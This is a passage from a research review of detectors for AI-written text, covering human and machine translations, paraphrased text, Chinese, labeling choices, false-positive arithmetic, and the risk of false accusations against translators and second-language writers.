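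The best result, 87.3%, is less than a point above the combined accuracy of 86.6% that InstructDGGC reached three years earlier. The two measures are nearly equivalent on this test set. Neither of the 2026 papers gives separate results for translations. If the 87.3% model did as well as InstructDGGC on summaries and paraphrases, it labeled about 77% of the translation texts correctly, compared with InstructDGGC's 75.6%.

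Training on more text of other kinds did not help. The October models were trained on ten times as many texts as the May models and scored slightly lower, although much of the difference is due to the cut-off. With an ideal cut-off, the main October model would have scored 86.5% instead of 83.5%.

Adding paraphrases to the training data didn't help much either. Mady and colleagues had a small language model reword some of the training texts and kept the versions that stayed close in meaning. Training on these raised balanced accuracy on the new texts from 84.0% to 84.5%, which could be chance, and lowered it on another collection, MAGE, from 93.2% to 90.4%.

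The October paper says that HC3-SI was for evaluation only, which would make this a much harder test. But the paper's 148,040 English training texts from HC3 Plus are too many to all be answers. Su and colleagues list 95,745 English training texts in HC3-SI, and subtracting these leaves 52,295 that could be answers.

The class counts fit this reading. If half of the HC3-SI training texts are human-written, as in the test set, then so are 67.7% of the remaining 52,295, close to the 67.9% among the English test answers. The models' 84% to 86% should therefore be compared with the 2023 results after retraining. The comparison with the nine public detectors is also uneven. Mady and colleagues acknowledge that their system was trained partly on HC3, which was external data for the others.

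### Newer translations and longer passages

Yemanberhan and colleagues studied only translations, using newer models than the GPT-3.5 version used for HC3-SI. They trained detectors on 60,000 human translations from European Union legislative documents and 60,000 translations by four freely available models. The human and machine translations came from the same source sentences, so a detector couldn't use the subject matter to tell them apart. The test sets added medical and conversational texts, and translations by three commercial models that the detectors had not trained on: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

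The team also asked those three commercial models to judge whether translations were human or machine. On English text, the models correctly identified 68% to 90% of the human translations but only 14% to 30% of the machine ones. Averaging the two recalls for each model gives balanced accuracies of 42% to 57%, about the same as guessing. Adding six labeled examples to the prompt did not reliably help. In Spanish, it lowered the share of machine translations identified from 56%–60% to 25%–41%.

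Trained detectors did better, but they partly learned to recognize particular translation systems. On single English sentences, they detected 73% to 88% of translations by the four systems used in their training and 63% to 77% of those by three other systems.

The same results imply a high rate of false positives. On medical sentences, the two detectors caught about 69% of the machine translations but had balanced accuracies of 52% and 51%, so they must have wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the human translations. On legislative sentences, the kind they were trained on, the implied rate is about 40%.

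Longer passages usually made detection easier. When Yemanberhan and colleagues joined consecutive sentences into passages of up to 300 tokens, typically two to five sentences, balanced accuracy in English changed as follows:

| Text | mDeBERTa, sentence | mDeBERTa, passage | XLM-R, sentence | XLM-R, passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative | 66% | 80% | 71% | 66% |
| Medical | 52% | 74% | 51% | 86% |
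| Conversational | 58% | 76% | 54% | 80% |

mDeBERTa and XLM-R are multilingual relatives of DeBERTa and RoBERTa. With passages, the implied share of human translations wrongly flagged falls to between 18% and 36%. Since the translations in HC3 Plus are mostly single sentences, some of the difficulty there probably comes from their length, and a whole translated article might be much easier to classify. The gain may be smaller in practice, though. The translation systems seem to have worked sentence by sentence, so the joined passages could contain breaks in continuity that a translation of a whole document would not have.

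The quality of a translation also affects detection, but not for every detector. The team scored each machine translation with COMET, a program that compares it with the source and a human translation. The prompted commercial models flagged about 46% of the low-scoring translations and 16% of the high-scoring ones. When given passages, mDeBERTa flagged 88% and 55%, respectively. These results fit Su and colleagues' explanation that a translation is hard to detect when it resembles a human one. When given single sentences, however, mDeBERTa and XLM-R caught about as many good translations as bad ones, so they must have been relying on something other than translation mistakes.

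Some of the "human" translations may be machine output that a person corrected, which would make any detector look worse than it is. Yemanberhan and colleagues could not rule this out.

### Chinese

*DETECTRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 3.46 million texts in eight languages, provides recent evidence on Chinese. Four commercial models each produced AI texts by summarizing a human text in one sentence and then writing a new text from the summary. This gives a model far more freedom than translation does, so the task is closer to HC3's questions and answers.

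An mDeBERTa detector trained on the collection had an F1 score above 99% in every language, including Chinese, so detectors can evidently do as well in Chinese as in English with suitable training data. This adds to the suspicion that faulty training texts, rather than the language, caused the drop in performance on Chinese answers when Su and colleagues trained on HC3 Plus. But Wu and colleagues did not test translations of human texts into Chinese, on which the best detector of 2023 scored only 65%.

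Chinese is harder for some detectors that do not learn from labeled examples. Binoculars, one such detector, scored about 60% in Chinese and Arabic and about 75% in English and German on texts that a model had polished, expanded or condensed. Short texts were also harder to classify in Chinese, Arabic and Russian than in the other languages, but the gap narrowed as the texts got longer.

### What should count as AI text?

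In HC3-SI, ChatGPT reworded texts that people had written, so the ideas and their order came from people. People also reword texts that ChatGPT wrote. The result also keeps the meaning of the earlier text, but the ideas and their order come from ChatGPT.

*Trace Is In Sentences* (September 2025) describes a detector for the second case. It splits a text into sentences, uses RoBERTa to turn each one into a list of numbers, and looks for patterns in how the sentences relate to each other. Changing individual words should leave these relations mostly intact. On texts translated into another language and back, the detector was 98.6% accurate in English and 94.8% in Chinese. A RoBERTa detector trained only on HC3's answers scored 87.2% and 80.2%, still much better than the 58% and 63% that Su and colleagues' equivalent detector scored on HC3-SI's translations.

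A detector's high accuracy on altered AI text is therefore weak evidence that it can detect AI translations of human text. The structure of a translated article comes from its human author, so a detector that relies on structure may find nothing unusual in it. If the text is a single sentence, the detector has no relations between sentences to examine.

Researchers also disagree about how to label text that combines human and model writing. HC3 Plus labels a human question reworded by ChatGPT as ChatGPT's text. When Mady and colleagues added paraphrases to their training data, each one apparently kept the label of the original, so a human text reworded by a model would still count as human. This conflict between the labels may be one reason the paraphrases helped so little.

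Wu and colleagues add a third class for human texts that a model has polished, expanded or condensed. They argue that people generally accept such help, while rules usually restrict text that a model wrote entirely. The extra class makes detection harder, especially on unfamiliar material. On subject areas missing from the training data, mDeBERTa's F1 score fell from 96% with two classes to 79% with three. Text length also mattered more with three classes. As texts grew from 64 to 512 tokens, the score rose from 66% to 97%, compared with 96% to nearly 100% with two classes.

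The right label depends on why someone is checking. A publisher that has paid for a human translation wants to know whether a machine produced it. A teacher grading the argument of an essay may not mind if the student wrote it in Spanish and used a translation tool. Yemanberhan and colleagues want to keep machine translations out of the data used to train language models, and for that purpose it doesn't matter who had the original idea. A detector with only two labels can't serve all these purposes, so its users need to decide whether translated or polished human work counts as AI text before they test the detector.

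### What a flag is worth

Even with the labels settled, a flag can be weak evidence. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 translations from German into English, of which ChatGPT produced 100, and checks them with the released detector that Su and colleagues tested in 2023. It recognized 66% of human translations and 46% of ChatGPT's, so the result would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
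| ChatGPT's translations | 46 | 54 | 100 |
| Human translations | 306 | 594 | 900 |
| **Total** | **352** | **648** | **1,000** |

Only 46 of the 352 flags, or 13%, are correct. Before the check, each translation had a 10% chance of being ChatGPT's. A flag raises that chance to 13%, and no flag lowers it to 8%. The agency therefore learns almost nothing from the check and wrongly casts suspicion on 306 human translations.

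If *p* is the share of AI texts, *r* the recall on them and *f* the share of human texts wrongly flagged, the proportion of correct flags is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The best detector in *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* recognized 90.0% of the AI texts and 84.7% of the human texts in English HC3-SI, averaged over five runs. With the same 1,000 texts, it would flag 90 of ChatGPT's 100 and about 138 of the 900 human ones, so about 39% of its flags would be correct. That is probably too high for translations, because the recognition rates also cover summaries and paraphrases. For nine in ten flags to be correct at the same recall, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 10 of the human texts, or 1.1%.

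A test of a detector should report both error rates, because a single accuracy figure can hide changes in them. In the May 2026 paper, resetting the cut-off for HC3-SI raised balanced accuracy by only 0.48 points, but the detector then wrongly flagged fewer human texts and missed more of ChatGPT's. That change would matter a great deal to an agency worried about false accusations.

Both rates also need measuring on the kind of text the detector will judge. With one version of the DeBERTa detector and an unchanged cut-off, the share of human texts wrongly flagged was:

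- 0.6% for HC3's answers
- 18% for the human texts in HC3-SI
- 24% for paragraphs from research papers published before 2022
- 44% for a large mixed collection called AI-Text-Detection-Pile

Detection also depends on which model wrote the text. The same detector caught 99.6% of answers by Gemini 2.0 Flash but 82.7% of those by Gemini 3.0 Pro, in a smaller and harder test. All the AI-written texts in HC3-SI come from GPT-3.5, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a detector can catch translations by a current model.

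### Translators and second-language writers

The error rates on human translations show that translators face a particular risk of false accusation. One possible reason is that translations have recognizable patterns, which linguists call translationese. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to tell original European Parliament speeches from human translations. The classifiers used features such as sentence length and the order of parts of speech, and were over 99% accurate in English, German, Spanish and Greek.

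When Valentini and colleagues applied the classifiers to text written by Gemini and Llama models, they found some signs of translation in every language, and more outside English. If AI text and human translations share these features, a detector could learn to treat them as evidence of AI and flag human translations as AI-written. The team did not test AI-text detectors, so this remains a hypothesis.

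There is less evidence about people who write in a second language. Mady and colleagues warn that false positives are a particular risk for non-native speakers and recommend that detectors only support decisions, with human oversight and a way to appeal. But they did not measure error rates for these writers, and Wu and colleagues did not include a writer's first language among their eight dimensions of evaluation. A low false-positive rate on either team's test sets therefore doesn't show that a detector is safe to use on a second-language student's essay. A school would need to test the detector on essays by such students when it already knows how each essay was written, including some written with a translation tool if the school's rules allow one.
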